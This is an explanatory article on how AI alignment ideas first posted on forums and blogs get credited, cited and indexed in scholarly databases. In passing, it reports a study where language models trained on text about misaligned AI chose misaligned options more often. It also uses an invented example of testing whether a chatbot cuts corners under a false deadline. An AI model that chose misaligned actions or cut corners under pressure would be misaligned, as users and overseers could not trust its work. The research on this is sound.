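# Credit, priority and citation for AI alignment ideas published on forums and blogs

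## Where alignment ideas appear and how research credit works

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want and to keep very capable systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work first appears outside scholarly publishing, in forum posts, blog posts, comments and shared documents. This is called informal publication, which means making research public without peer review or a scholarly repository. Universities, funders and citation databases mostly count papers, so the person who first made an idea public is not always the person who becomes known for it. Forum authors complain that papers leave out their posts, and academics complain that posts repeat published work without citing it.

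### Venues and what they check

LessWrong is a public forum, founded in 2009, that covers rationality, philosophy and AI. Anyone can open an account. Moderators look over the first contributions of new users, but nobody referees a post before it appears.

The Alignment Forum is a narrower site that the LessWrong team runs on the same code and database. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong. According to the topic page about it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community, the Alignment Forum entered beta on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October 2018. It replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum.

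The AI Alignment Forum restricts who can post. Its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people. Members post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. The team tends to offer membership only once several existing members are excited about a person's work, and working on alignment professionally does not qualify someone. Non-members can submit a post for review, and it appears on LessWrong immediately. In a notice to non-members, the team promises to accept or reject the post for the Alignment Forum within three days and to give at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection.

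A non-member's post on the Alignment Forum has passed a light check for relevance and quality. Members have been vetted themselves, but their posts are not checked. In a 2021 LessWrong discussion, *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, someone on the site's team said that most people with posts on the site are non-members and compared members to curators.

Only the author checks a post on a personal blog. AI laboratories and research nonprofits also publish full papers and short notes on their own websites. Any review happens inside the organisation, and outsiders seldom know what it involved.

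arXiv is a free online repository of preprints, which are papers that authors release before or without peer review. Its moderators check that a submission fits the subject area and has the form of a scholarly paper, and newcomers generally need an endorsement from an established author. They do not judge whether the results are right. That is the job of reviewers at the large machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where several people read each submission and assess its soundness, novelty and importance. The process takes months, and the conferences excuse authors from comparing their work with very recent papers.

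### The field's output in 2022

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed count of alignment writing across these venues, though it is now out of date. Its corpus contains texts from eight kinds of source.

| Source | Documents |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
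| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Full-length manuscripts outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

They took the forum posts from GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for the site, on 21 March 2022, leaving out meetup announcements. For arXiv, they started from a 2020 bibliography of alignment papers and added two more bibliographies, the papers mentioned in a popular alignment newsletter, and papers they found themselves. They also collected more than 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only as a baseline.

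The three-to-one ratio of forum posts to arXiv papers in these figures is unreliable. The number of arXiv papers dropped steeply after 2019 while forum posts kept climbing, and the researchers suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and added 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold. With those included, arXiv holds more alignment work than the forum does. But the classifier was only moderately good, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it probably let in papers from outside the field. It also searched only one section of arXiv. Neither 707 nor the larger total is a reliable count of alignment papers. The corpus shows that a great deal of alignment research was on forums in 2022, but it cannot show that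 most of it was.

When Kirchner and colleagues grouped the texts by similarity, theoretical work (on the foundations of alignment, human values and governance) tended to be on the Alignment Forum, and applied work with trained systems tended to be on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a handful, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. If citation practices favor papers over posts, they mainly disadvantage theorists who work alone or with a few coauthors.

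The count stops some months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it does not describe the field since then.

### Why so much of the work began on forums

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum considered journals and conferences but decided that a forum would serve a young field better, because it offered immediate publication, easy linking and a "distributed rating of quality" by readers' votes. Those votes also produce the scores known as karma. Comments were useful too, since an author could post a half-formed argument in the morning and have objections from specialists by the evening.

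Some of this work also had few other places to appear. Machine learning conferences favour experiments and theorems, and an informal argument about how a future system might behave often contains neither. The academic who started the 2021 exchange about membership reported that candidates for professorships avoided long-term AI safety in their job talks because they thought it would lose them the offer. This is one person's account, but that person worked on the subject at a university. Some contributors had no institutional affiliation, and the Alignment Forum's team named LessWrong as the best place for them to start.

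The forums are not always more open than academia. The same academic had applied three times for membership of the Alignment Forum without a reply, and found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum. The forum's team answered that it had meant the form only to collect information for later rounds of invitations, not to serve as an application in the usual sense. It added that almost all the researchers it consulted when setting up the site had refused to take part in an open forum, because they expected the discussion there to be poor. The academic also worried about reputation, and did not want a review of interpretability research to appear only on LessWrong, which newcomers would take for a forum about rationality.

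### Credit, priority, attribution and citation

An invented example helps to separate four words that people often use interchangeably.

In March, Ana, a programmer with no research job, comments on LessWrong that one could test whether a chatbot cuts corners under pressure by giving it a false deadline and comparing its work with what it produces without one. In June, Ben publishes a post with a full procedure for the test and credits Ana's comment for the idea. The next spring, Chen and two colleagues at a large laboratory run the test on several models and put a paper on arXiv. They cite Ben's post in the reference list and thank Ana in the acknowledgements.

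*Priority* is recognition for being the first to make something public. Ana has it for the idea, Ben for the procedure, and Chen's group for the results. *Attribution* is any statement of where an idea came from. Ben's remark about the comment, the entry in the reference list, and the thanks are all attributions. Only the entry in the reference list is a *citation*, and citation databases count nothing else. Ben may therefore gain one citation, if the database has a record of the post, and Ana gains none.

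*Credit* is broader than all of these. It includes what other researchers believe about who did the work and what they give in return, such as invitations, grants and jobs. *The reward system of science*, a 2017 academic article, likewise treats recognition as involving both symbolic and material rewards. If colleagues start calling the procedure "the Chen test", Chen's group will receive most of the credit even though the group attributed everything properly.

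Suppose Chen had never seen the comment or the post and thought of the test independently. Ana still had the idea first, but nobody took it from her. If the paper mentions neither Ana nor Ben, someone who reads only the paper cannot tell whether the authors thought of the test independently or read the post and left it out.

### Merton on priority

The standard account of why researchers care so much about being first comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. His *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) restates it as a theory of property. In this theory, a scientist comes to own a finding only by publishing it for others to use, and in return, those who use it acknowledge the source. Recognition by peers is the basic reward, and the others, including income, promotion and access to equipment, derive from it.

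For Merton, then, a citation both directs readers to material they may want to check or use and records whose property the idea is. Omitting a citation can therefore harm the reader as well as the uncited author. He allowed that many missing references are not slights, because some ideas become so familiar that people use them without naming anyone. He called this "obliteration by incorporation."

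Merton tied ownership to work that is generally accessible, preferably in articles and books "that enter the archives". Anyone with a browser can read a forum post, but it is much less clear whether the post has entered the archives, and Merton, who wrote before web forums existed, did not address the question. Much of the disagreement about citing posts seems to be about whether a public post is a publication that gives its author ownership of the idea, or whether ownership begins only with a paper.

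In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also argued that disputes over priority are so awkward because scientists are expected to be original, which makes them want recognition for coming first, and humble, which makes them ashamed of wanting it. He offered a rule of thumb that when a biography says a scientist cared nothing for priority, a fight over priority will probably turn up some pages later. One of his examples is the surgeon William Halsted, whom fellow surgeon Harvey Cushing described as indifferent to priority. The book in which Merton found Cushing's remark quoted also contains, about twenty pages later, a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work by five or six years.

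### Multiple discovery

Merton's 1963 article is mainly about multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same result independently. Such cases are common, and the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 by 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery comes within reach once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Merton went further with his 1961 hypothesis, quoted in the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have been made only once. This is hard to test, since an apparent exception can always be explained by saying that rivals gave up when they heard about the discovery.

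The weaker claim, that people often discover the same idea independently, is enough here. Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and work with similar models, so they are likely to arrive at the same ideas. A paper's resemblance to an earlier post is therefore poor evidence of copying on its own.

Merton thought it a mistake to regard every discovery after the first as wasted effort, because a published finding often goes unnoticed until somebody else finds it again. Repetition improves the chance that other scientists will hear of the finding, and gives some confirmation that it is true. Duplication can also help before anything is discovered. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed, so a funder who cuts the number of groups working on a problem to one may end up with no solution. On this view, a laboratory that unknowingly repeats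 a neglected forum post has still done something useful, although this does little for the person who wrote the post.

### The Matthew effect

Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), described how eminent scientists tend to receive disproportionate credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists receive too little for comparable ones. He took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. The effect appears mainly when scientists of unequal reputation write a paper together or when scientists of unequal rank independently make the same discovery.

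Merton's main evidence was the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said repeatedly that they got too much credit. He found them believable because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. That is a fair point, but their testimony doesn't show how large the effect is.

Merton later gave an example with citation counts. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers from a fully shared project back to back in the same journal, alternating the order of their names. The paper led by Lewontin, who was already well known to their audience of geneticists, drew about 525 citations, and the one led by Hubby drew about 310. Both men blamed the Matthew effect. The comparison is imperfect because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported results from applying it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected harsher treatment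 for his student S. K. Roy, who had run important experiments on rice but had no doctorate. Haldane wrote that people would conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it." Independent alignment researchers, who also lack the usual credentials, have reason to worry about the same inference.

The effect may still help ideas spread. Scientists cannot read everything, so they choose partly by author. In one study that Merton cites, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. He suggested that a single discovery by a famous scientist might become as visible as the same discovery made by several obscure ones. A large laboratory that publishes an idea from a little-read post could similarly bring it to many more people while drawing credit away from the person who had it first.

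Merton presented the point about visibility as a hypothesis. He proposed testing it by finding cases where scientists of unequal rank independently made the same discovery, and checking whether other researchers cited the higher-ranked scientist sooner and more often. The same test would suit forum posts and laboratory papers that contain the same idea, if someone could match the pairs and count citations to posts as reliably as citations to papers.

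The 1968 article relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that Merton later said it should have appeared under both their names. He wrote this in 1973 and repeated it in a footnote in 1988, but a formal citation to the article still names only him.

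## How forum posts get into the reference lists of papers, or fail to

A forum post gets into a paper's reference list only if the paper's author knows the post, considers it citable, writes a reference entry for it, and expects reviewers to accept it. Nobody has measured how many posts are left out at each step. Conference rules, reference lists and audits of references give some idea of what goes wrong.

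### Knowing the post and judging it citable

The simplest reason for a missing citation is that the author never saw the post. Researchers look for related work largely in scholarly databases, which omit many forum posts, so someone who does not read LessWrong can search carefully and still miss one. Under its conference policy, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) expects authors to cite all relevant refereed publications, but it may excuse them for not knowing unpublished work, especially if the work is recent or has few citations. This is reasonable, but it puts posts at a disadvantage, because few papers cite a typical post and that gives other authors an excuse for not knowing it.

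An author who has read the post must still decide whether it is the kind of source that papers cite. ACL's general rule favours citing it, since authors should cite relevant earlier research, whatever its form or date, and must credit anything that influenced them. In its author guidelines, ACL adds that they should cite research that appears sound even if nobody has reviewed it.

In a survey of computational linguistics authors, 86 percent said they read preprints at least sometimes, but only 54 percent said they cite them at least sometimes. Those who tended not to cite preprints preferred a published version where one existed, and they had doubts about work that had not been peer reviewed. The survey did not ask about forum posts, which authors presumably cite less readily because they look less like papers. Some forum users recommend putting posts on arXiv, partly because a machine learning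 paper looks more credible if it cites arXiv than if it cites a forum.

Lack of peer review cannot fully explain why some forum posts go uncited, because machine learning researchers often cite unreviewed work. The Qwen2.5 technical report, a preprint about a family of language models from Alibaba, had more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar by May 2026. Format, venue and the authors' standing probably matter too.

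### Writing the entry

Most machine learning authors keep their references in a format called BibTeX. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a LessWrong post, notes that the two forums offer no easy way to cite a post, while MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, supplies a ready-made entry. Yalvacer, in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, suspects that this inconvenience is a good part of why policy reports neglect forum research. Writing an entry by hand takes only a minute or two, so the inconvenience is more likely to deprive a post of a passing mention in a long report than of a citation in a paper that builds on it.

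Entries written by hand can also go wrong. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a bibliometric study, cites a 2022 post called "Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings". The entry gives the title, year and web address, but it lists the author as "Alignment Forum" instead of Richard Ngo, so a database that reads it cannot connect the citation with him. The same reference list names Anthropic as the author of a dataset repository, which is reasonable because the company released the data, but the forum did not write Ngo's post. Crediting the forum is more tempting when a post carries only a username, as many do.

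### Reviewers and reference checks

ACL asks reviewers to tell authors about relevant public research that a submission leaves out. It also tells reviewers not to penalise authors for missing a preprint that has no refereed version, particularly a recent or little-cited one. A reviewer who reads the forums can therefore get a post cited in the final version of a paper, but an author who leaves it out usually risks only a request to add it.

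Automated reference checking is a newer worry for papers that cite forum posts. Language models invent references, so conferences have begun to check for fabricated ones. ICLR used software to extract the references from its 2026 submissions and compare them with several bibliographic databases and web search results. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at each paper with flagged references. The organisers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. A web search will find a forum post, so a correctly cited one should pass this check.

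A check that relied on databases alone would wrongly flag more posts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large-scale estimate of how many references are invented, found that non-academic titles were one of the two most common reasons why a genuine reference failed to match. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, İlter (2026) checked a smaller sample, the 9,281 references in 50 survey papers about large language models. After two rounds of automated searching, 138 still had no match. İlter judged 57 of these to be grey literature, a category that includes blog posts, model documentation, technical reports and theses, and only seven to be fabricated or probably fabricated. An author who has heard of such checks might drop a post to be safe, although there seems to be no documented case of this.

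### What authors cite instead

An author who draws on a forum post may cite another work instead, often a later paper by the same people. Conference rules encourage a similar substitution for preprints. Reiter (2026), in *Please follow the rules for ARR ACL papers*, quotes the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, which tells authors citing an arXiv paper to check for a peer-reviewed version and cite that. Reiter agrees with the rule because published versions often contain improvements that reviewers required. ACL is a little more flexible and asks for the refereed version "in addition to or instead of" the preprint. Neither rule mentions forum posts, but an author who applies the same reasoning to them will cite the paper and leave out the post.

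When the same people write a forum post and a later paper, citing only the paper still credits them but may date their idea too late. One example is activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. Alex Turner and colleagues described a version of it on LessWrong in May 2023 and released a paper later that year. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi et al., 2025) credits the initial work to "Turner et al., 2024" and "Li et al., 2023a". Li's paper appeared in June 2023, a few weeks after Turner's post, but the years in the citations suggest that Li's group came first. When the later paper has different coauthors from the post, citing it instead of the post also moves credit from some people to others.

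Surveys also receive citations that might otherwise go to the work they summarize. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, introduce mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, mostly by citing earlier surveys of it. This helps readers who want an overview. But any post that those surveys relied on gets no citation from the new paper, and readers looking for the original have to go through one more document.

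Some authors link to the post in a footnote. Readers can then find it, but citation databases don't count footnotes or acknowledgements.

A term can also spread without its source. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on text containing different amounts of discussion of AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate at which a model chose the misaligned option from 45 to 51 percent on one set of test questions. They call this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", and their introduction credits a 2025 essay that Turner published on LessWrong and his own website. The abstract uses the term without a citation, as abstracts normally do. Someone who takes the term from the abstract and cites only Tice and colleagues will cite a legitimate source but omit Turner's essay.

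If this goes on long enough, people stop naming any source, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. This does little harm to famous scientists, because readers already know whose idea it was, but a little-known forum author can lose credit for an idea before anyone has learned their name.

### How often papers cite posts

No published study appears to count how often papers cite LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts, though such a count is possible. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere*, counted scholarly citations of the London School of Economics' blogs, found that these citations were becoming more frequent, and identified the blog that scholars cited most. For the forums, there are only scattered remarks. In a comment on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, for example, an academic said they had cited EA Forum posts in articles and knew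 of others who had.

The largest recent count of AI safety papers does not cover their reference lists. Its compilers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 (except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place), and the model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The count also leaves out blog posts, as well as preprints and workshop papers that never reached the main conferences. For future work, the compilers suggested adding forum posts and analysing citation networks to see, for example, whether papers from established safety organisations cite independent researchers.

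İlter's audit of 50 surveys of language models in general gives a rough upper limit on how often such papers cite forum posts. The software classified 261 of the 9,281 references as grey literature, and checking by hand added another 79, bringing the total to 3.7 percent. That figure includes software, datasets and model documentation, so the share of blog posts must be lower, and the share of forum posts lower still. Alignment researchers read the forums more than most of the surveys' authors do, and probably cite them more.

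A small count of the works cited in the introductions of three papers discussed above gives some idea of what happens closer to the field. A work counts as a paper if a version is in a journal, in conference proceedings or on a preprint server. Reviewed papers and preprints share a column because many works are both, and their in-text citations look the same. Forum posts and other blog posts also share a column because the only one cited appeared on both a forum and a blog.

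| Introduction | Papers and preprints | Laboratory publications outside these venues | Forum or blog posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 13 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Wehner and colleagues | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Tice and colleagues | 12 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All three | 37 (88%) | 4 (10%) | 1 (2%) | 42 |

The one post is Turner's essay. Two of the laboratory publications describe the Claude 3.5 and Grok-3 models, and the other two are interpretability reports that Anthropic published on its own website. Those reports had no outside peer review before publication either, but both surveys cite one of them in the introduction.

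Both surveys cite forum posts further on. Shu and colleagues list 13 variants of the sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's activations into parts that people can interpret, and credit one variant to a 2024 forum post by Taggart. They also cite "Nostalgebraist, 2020", a LessWrong post under a username, to explain why one method of interpreting those parts makes sense. Wehner and colleagues cite two posts from 2024 as evidence that a model may represent a single concept in many separate ways. In one of them, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner reported 800 independent vectors that each push a model towards writing code. So the two surveys cite posts for particular results, but in their introductions, where they say who began a line of work, they name papers and laboratory reports. With two surveys, this could easily be chance. Both surveys cite these posts by author and year, as they do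 papers, so a reader cannot tell that they are posts without looking them up.

These percentages do not describe alignment papers in general, because the three papers were not drawn at random, two of them are surveys, and all three concern topics on which forum authors have been unusually active. With only 42 works, one more post would have doubled the share of posts. Even a larger sample would show only the citations that authors made, not how many posts they used but did not cite. Finding that out would require asking authors what they had read, or comparing the content of posts and papers case by case.

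### The case against citing posts

Some researchers think that posts mostly do not belong in reference lists. Nobody has refereed a post, but readers who see it in a reference list may assume that somebody has. Its author can also rewrite it after a paper has cited it. Posts vary widely in quality, and even Yalvacer, who wants a citation tool for the forums, thinks that most AI posts are unfit for citation in policy reports. No author can search every post and comment thread for an earlier version of an idea. Hiring committees and funders often treat citation counts as a sign of quality, so citing a weak post may give it undeserved standing.

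The usual reply is that a citation records a debt and does not certify quality. This is right for one of the two uses of citation that Merton described, but less so for the other. If a paper cites a post as evidence that a method works, readers depend on an experiment that no referee has examined, and they should know that. If the paper cites the post as the source of an idea, the post's quality does not matter. In the invented example of the chatbot test, Chen's group would owe Ben a citation even if they had needed to fix a flaw in his procedure. They could write that Ben proposed the test in a forum post and that they found a mistake in it. The problem of scale also largely disappears, since authors owe this kind of debt only for things they have read.

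The objection that the text can change also applies partly to preprints. The first version of İlter's audit, from January 2026, reported that 17 percent of citations in the surveys led to no identifiable work. The second version, from November, put fabricated references at 0.14 percent and attributed the earlier figure mainly to errors in the audit's software. A reader who followed a citation to the wrong version would find a very different figure. However, arXiv keeps numbered versions, so an author can specify which one they used, while someone citing a post has to rely on an access date or an archived copy.

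The worry about citation counts is harder to answer. A count does not show whether authors cited a post because they relied on it, to correct it or just to say where they got an idea. The same is true of citations to papers, but a paper has more often passed some other check.

### What research-integrity guidance requires

Guidance on research integrity mostly supports the view that citation records a debt. In *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, a guide on the website of the US Office of Research Integrity, Roig argues that authors have a moral obligation to credit the source of an idea even when it came from a casual conversation with someone outside research. His example is a 1979 *Scientific American* article on how people perceive shades of grey, in which Alan Gilchrist noted in parentheses that John Robinson had helped him develop a promising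 lead. Robinson was a plumber in the town where Gilchrist spent his summers. The same reasoning seems to apply to a programmer's public post.

Roig also warns about unconscious plagiarism, in which someone comes across an idea, forgets where it came from, and later mistakes it for their own. People who skim dozens of forum posts a week seem especially prone to this. An author may therefore sincerely but wrongly deny having taken an idea from a post.

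ALLEA's *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023) defines plagiarism as using other people's work or ideas without proper credit "to the original source", with no exception for unreviewed sources. It also lists selective or inaccurate citation as an unacceptable practice. On a strict reading, an author who took an idea from a post and cites only somebody else's later paper has not met the code's standard. The code applies to private as well as publicly funded research, so in principle it covers company laboratories.

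The US federal rule is narrower. The Department of Health and Human Services revised it in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and it governs research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes little alignment work. Its definition of plagiarism, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plagiarism*, covers the appropriation of another person's ideas without appropriate credit but excludes "authorship or credit disputes". A forum author bringing a complaint under such a rule would probably have to show that the researchers took the idea, not just that the two ideas were very similar. There would be little evidence of this unless one of the researchers had commented on the post, linked to it or discussed it with somebody, because forums do not publish lists of who has read a post.

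## Indexing, permanent identifiers and archiving of forum posts

A database can count citations to a post only if it has a record of the post. Google Scholar creates records from web pages and reference lists, while Crossref and OpenAlex work mainly from identifiers that publishers and repositories register. A post can therefore have citations in Google Scholar but be missing from OpenAlex.

### How Google Scholar makes a record

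According to Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, software robots find articles by following links, much as they do for ordinary Google search. The guidelines recommend keeping every article within ten simple links of the home page. Each article needs its own web address, and visitors must be able to see the full text or the abstract without signing in, clicking or scrolling. If a site often fails to respond, its articles can drop out of the index.

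Ideas that first appear in comments don't fit the rule of one address per article. A comment shares a page with the post above it, and Google Scholar cannot properly index several works on one page. LessWrong's "quick takes", short notes that an author adds as comments on a single permanent page, have the same problem.

After a robot fetches a page, a second program looks for the author, date and title in the citation metadata, the machine-readable fields in the page's header. Google requires a title, at least one author and a publication date. If any of these is missing, the program ignores all the metadata and uses the page's layout instead. It takes the largest text near the top as the title and looks for the authors in slightly smaller type just before or after it. If the website's name is in larger type than the title, the program may record that name as the title.

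Google Scholar identifies citations by searching each document for a section headed "References" or "Bibliography", splitting it into entries and trying to match each entry to a record. Forum posts usually credit earlier work with a link mid-sentence, which is not the format Google asks for. Google Scholar may therefore count a paper's citation of a post but not that post's links to the posts it builds on. One participant in the 2022 thread *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* believed that Google counts links to an article as citations, but Google's guidelines describe only reference lists.

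Google Scholar also lists works that it finds only in other documents' references, and labels them as citations. A post or comment can get a record this way even if Google Scholar's robots never crawl it, provided that papers give it a proper reference entry.

According to its *Publisher Support* page, Google Scholar groups the versions of a work and pools their citations, which can raise the work considerably in search results. When it can read the publisher's full text, it makes that the main version. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar* notes that the versions can be on different websites and in different formats, as long as their content is very similar. Google Scholar should therefore treat the LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies of a post as one work, but it may treat a post and a heavily rewritten paper as two and divide the citations between them.

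Google adds new papers several times a week, but corrections to existing records usually take six to nine months to appear and can take years on very large websites.

### An example with Gwern Branwen's tags

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes long essays on AI and other subjects at gwern.net, got the site into Google Scholar by adding a few tags to the header of each page. Branwen copied the tags from the physicist Michael Nielsen's websites, which Google Scholar already listed, and was not sure which were necessary. Three of them matter most, going by Google's guidelines.

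Suppose that Ben, who wrote up the false-deadline test in the earlier invented example, has the surname Ortiz and publishes his procedure on a personal website with these tags:

```
<meta name="citation_title" content="A False-Deadline Test for Chatbots">
<meta name="citation_author" content="Ben Ortiz">
<meta name="citation_publication_date" content="2025/6/12">
```

Branwen's template has two more citation tags, one for the address of the full text and one to mark it as free to read. It also has several tags that social media sites use for previews. Google doesn't ask for any of these tags in its guidelines.

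If a crawler finds Ben Ortiz's page and Google accepts it as scholarly, the record will give his name, the title and the year 2025. When Chen's group posts its paper on arXiv the next spring, Google should match its reference to Ortiz with this record and add one citation. Small changes to the page's header would change these results.

| Header of Ben's page | Likely record in Google Scholar |
|---|---|
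| Title, "Ben Ortiz" and date | Correct title, author and year |
| Title and "Ben Ortiz", but no date | Title, author and year all guessed from the layout |
| No tags | The same guess, sometimes with the site's name as the title |
| Title, date and the username "deadline_ben" | Correct title and year, with "deadline_ben" as the author |

Google Scholar can't identify "deadline_ben" as a username, so it would list Ortiz under that name. If Chen's group then cited "Ortiz", the program might fail to match the citation to the entry, or create a second record for the same post. If they cited "deadline_ben", the match would probably work, but someone looking up Ben Ortiz would not find the post. Authors can fix some of this by manually adding works to their Google Scholar profiles. Branwen periodically merges records that Google Scholar has wrongly split, and finds papers that use the site's datasets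 by searching for "gwern" and checking each result. This problem is common because many forum authors have reasons for not using their real names.

Google Scholar indexes works automatically, so it lets in errors that a librarian would catch. In 2016 it had a record called "Title of article" with 128 citations. A record shows only that the software classified something as a scholarly work, not that the work is good.

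### Databases built on DOI registries

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is the most common persistent identifier for scholarly work. Crossref, a non-profit registry, relies on its members, mostly publishers, to register a DOI for each article and supply the title, authors, date and usually the reference list. It does not search the web for articles. Crossref links each reference to the DOI of the cited work. If that work is a forum post without a DOI, the reference stays in the citing paper's record as unlinked text.

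OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research from the non-profit OurResearch, combines Crossref's records with others from repositories such as arXiv. It includes some works without a DOI, but its sources do not normally include ordinary LessWrong posts. In the invented example, Google Scholar might credit Ben with one citation while OpenAlex had no record of his post.

The difference affects citation research as well as individual authors. Google Scholar does not offer bulk downloads of its data, so people who study large numbers of citations tend to use open sources such as OpenAlex. In those studies, a post that dozens of papers cite can appear uncited.

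### What the forums have done

On 9 November 2022, Peter Slattery noticed that Google Scholar now returned EA Forum posts. In the thread he started, one participant replied that Alignment Forum posts had been visible on Google Scholar for some time. The titles in the search results were wrong, which DAOMaxi, a participant who worked in search engine optimisation, blamed on the lack of citation metadata. DAOMaxi also reported that a search restricted to the forum's address gave about 48 results. Another participant thought that Google had found the posts through citations in academic articles.

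The figure of 48 is weak evidence of how many posts Google Scholar had indexed. Google Scholar warns that this kind of search covers only the main version of each work, and that the total is usually estimated from a small part of the index. It recommends instead searching for several dozen titles one at a time, which nobody in the thread reported doing.

JP Addison, a developer for the EA Forum, had the code for the missing tags ready within a few days, but worried that Google would treat the site as spam because most of its posts are not academic. DAOMaxi was more than 90 percent confident that Google would pick out the relevant posts and ignore the rest, but based this only on professional experience. Google's written rules partly support Addison's worry, since they require a website to "consist primarily of scholarly articles". In practice Google seems more lenient, since it had already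 listed posts from both forums.

LessWrong users have also asked for a tool that generates a reference entry for a post. Leon Lang proposed one on 8 January 2023. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that it would be mildly useful, but much less so unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. Yalvacer later asked for a citation tool too, in a series of short posts that runs into 2026. A member of the site's team answered that the option could go in each post's menu, along with a PDF export, and offered to review and accept the code if somebody wrote it. The team had once nearly finished a PDF export but shelved it. Someone also suggested telling authors that other people are more likely to cite them if they use their real names.

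Users of other sites have made similar requests. In *Add the ability to cite questions and answers*, ahsteele asked the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to extend the citation button from its mathematics and theoretical computer science sites to the rest of the network, because a paper had relied heavily on its user experience design site.

LessWrong now supplies some citation metadata. In November 2026, the header of *papetoast's Shortforms* (2023), one user's page of quick takes, had title and author tags but no publication date tag. Under Google's rule, the program would ignore both tags and use the page's layout instead. The record might still be correct, because the layout is close to the one Google recommends, with the title as a heading and "by papetoast" and a date below it. Ordinary posts may well have the date tag, since a page of quick takes is unusual in containing notes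 written at many different times.

If ordinary posts also lack the date, adding it should be a small job. The EA Forum and LessWrong both run on LessWrong's public codebase, *Forum Magnum*, so one volunteer could probably fix both.

### What authors can do themselves

An author can have a post indexed, archived or given a permanent identifier without waiting for the forum to do it. The methods differ in how much work they take and in which databases will list the post.

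| Remedy | What it takes | Google Scholar | DOI | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF on a personal website | Formatting and one upload | Usually within weeks | No | No |
| Deposit on Zenodo or OSF | Formatting, one upload and a short form | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Rogue Scholar | A suitable blog and one application | Possible | Yes, for each post | Yes |
| Printed collection | Editing, design and printing | Possible, usually as one book | Not usually | Yes, on paper |
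| Yearly compilation on arXiv | An editor, every year | Yes, as one document | Yes, for the whole volume | Yes |

Posting a PDF on a personal website is the simplest way to get a paper into Google Scholar. Google Scholar tells individual authors to put the title in large type on the first page with the authors just below it, end with a list of references, and link to the file from a page of publications. Its robots should then find the paper within several weeks. This doesn't get the paper into OpenAlex, and the file disappears if the author stops paying for the website.

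Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives each upload a DOI and keeps the file. If the author uploads a revised text, Zenodo gives the new version its own DOI and keeps the old one. OSF, a research platform from the non-profit Center for Open Science, also provides DOIs. Neither service has referees, so a DOI from them is not evidence of quality. If papers keep citing the forum address instead of the DOI, the deposit will look uncited in OpenAlex, so the author should put the DOI and a suggested reference at the top of the post. Of the five options, a deposit probably gives the most benefit for the effort when other researchers are likely to cite a single post.

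Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, began in 2023. It copies the full text of each post from the blog's feed and registers a DOI with Crossref. It also accepts old posts. After applying, the blogger has almost nothing more to do. But Rogue Scholar accepts whole blogs rather than individual posts, and the blogs must allow others to reuse their content, so it suits a researcher with a personal blog better than someone who occasionally posts on LessWrong.

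Publishing posts as books takes much more work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early LessWrong posts later came out in book form, according to the EA Forum's page on LessWrong, and the LessWrong team has since printed several sets of essays chosen in its annual reviews. Google Scholar includes scholarly books from Google's book search, but a record for a whole book does little to help the author of one chapter. The collections also contain only posts that were already popular, and their authors need the help least.

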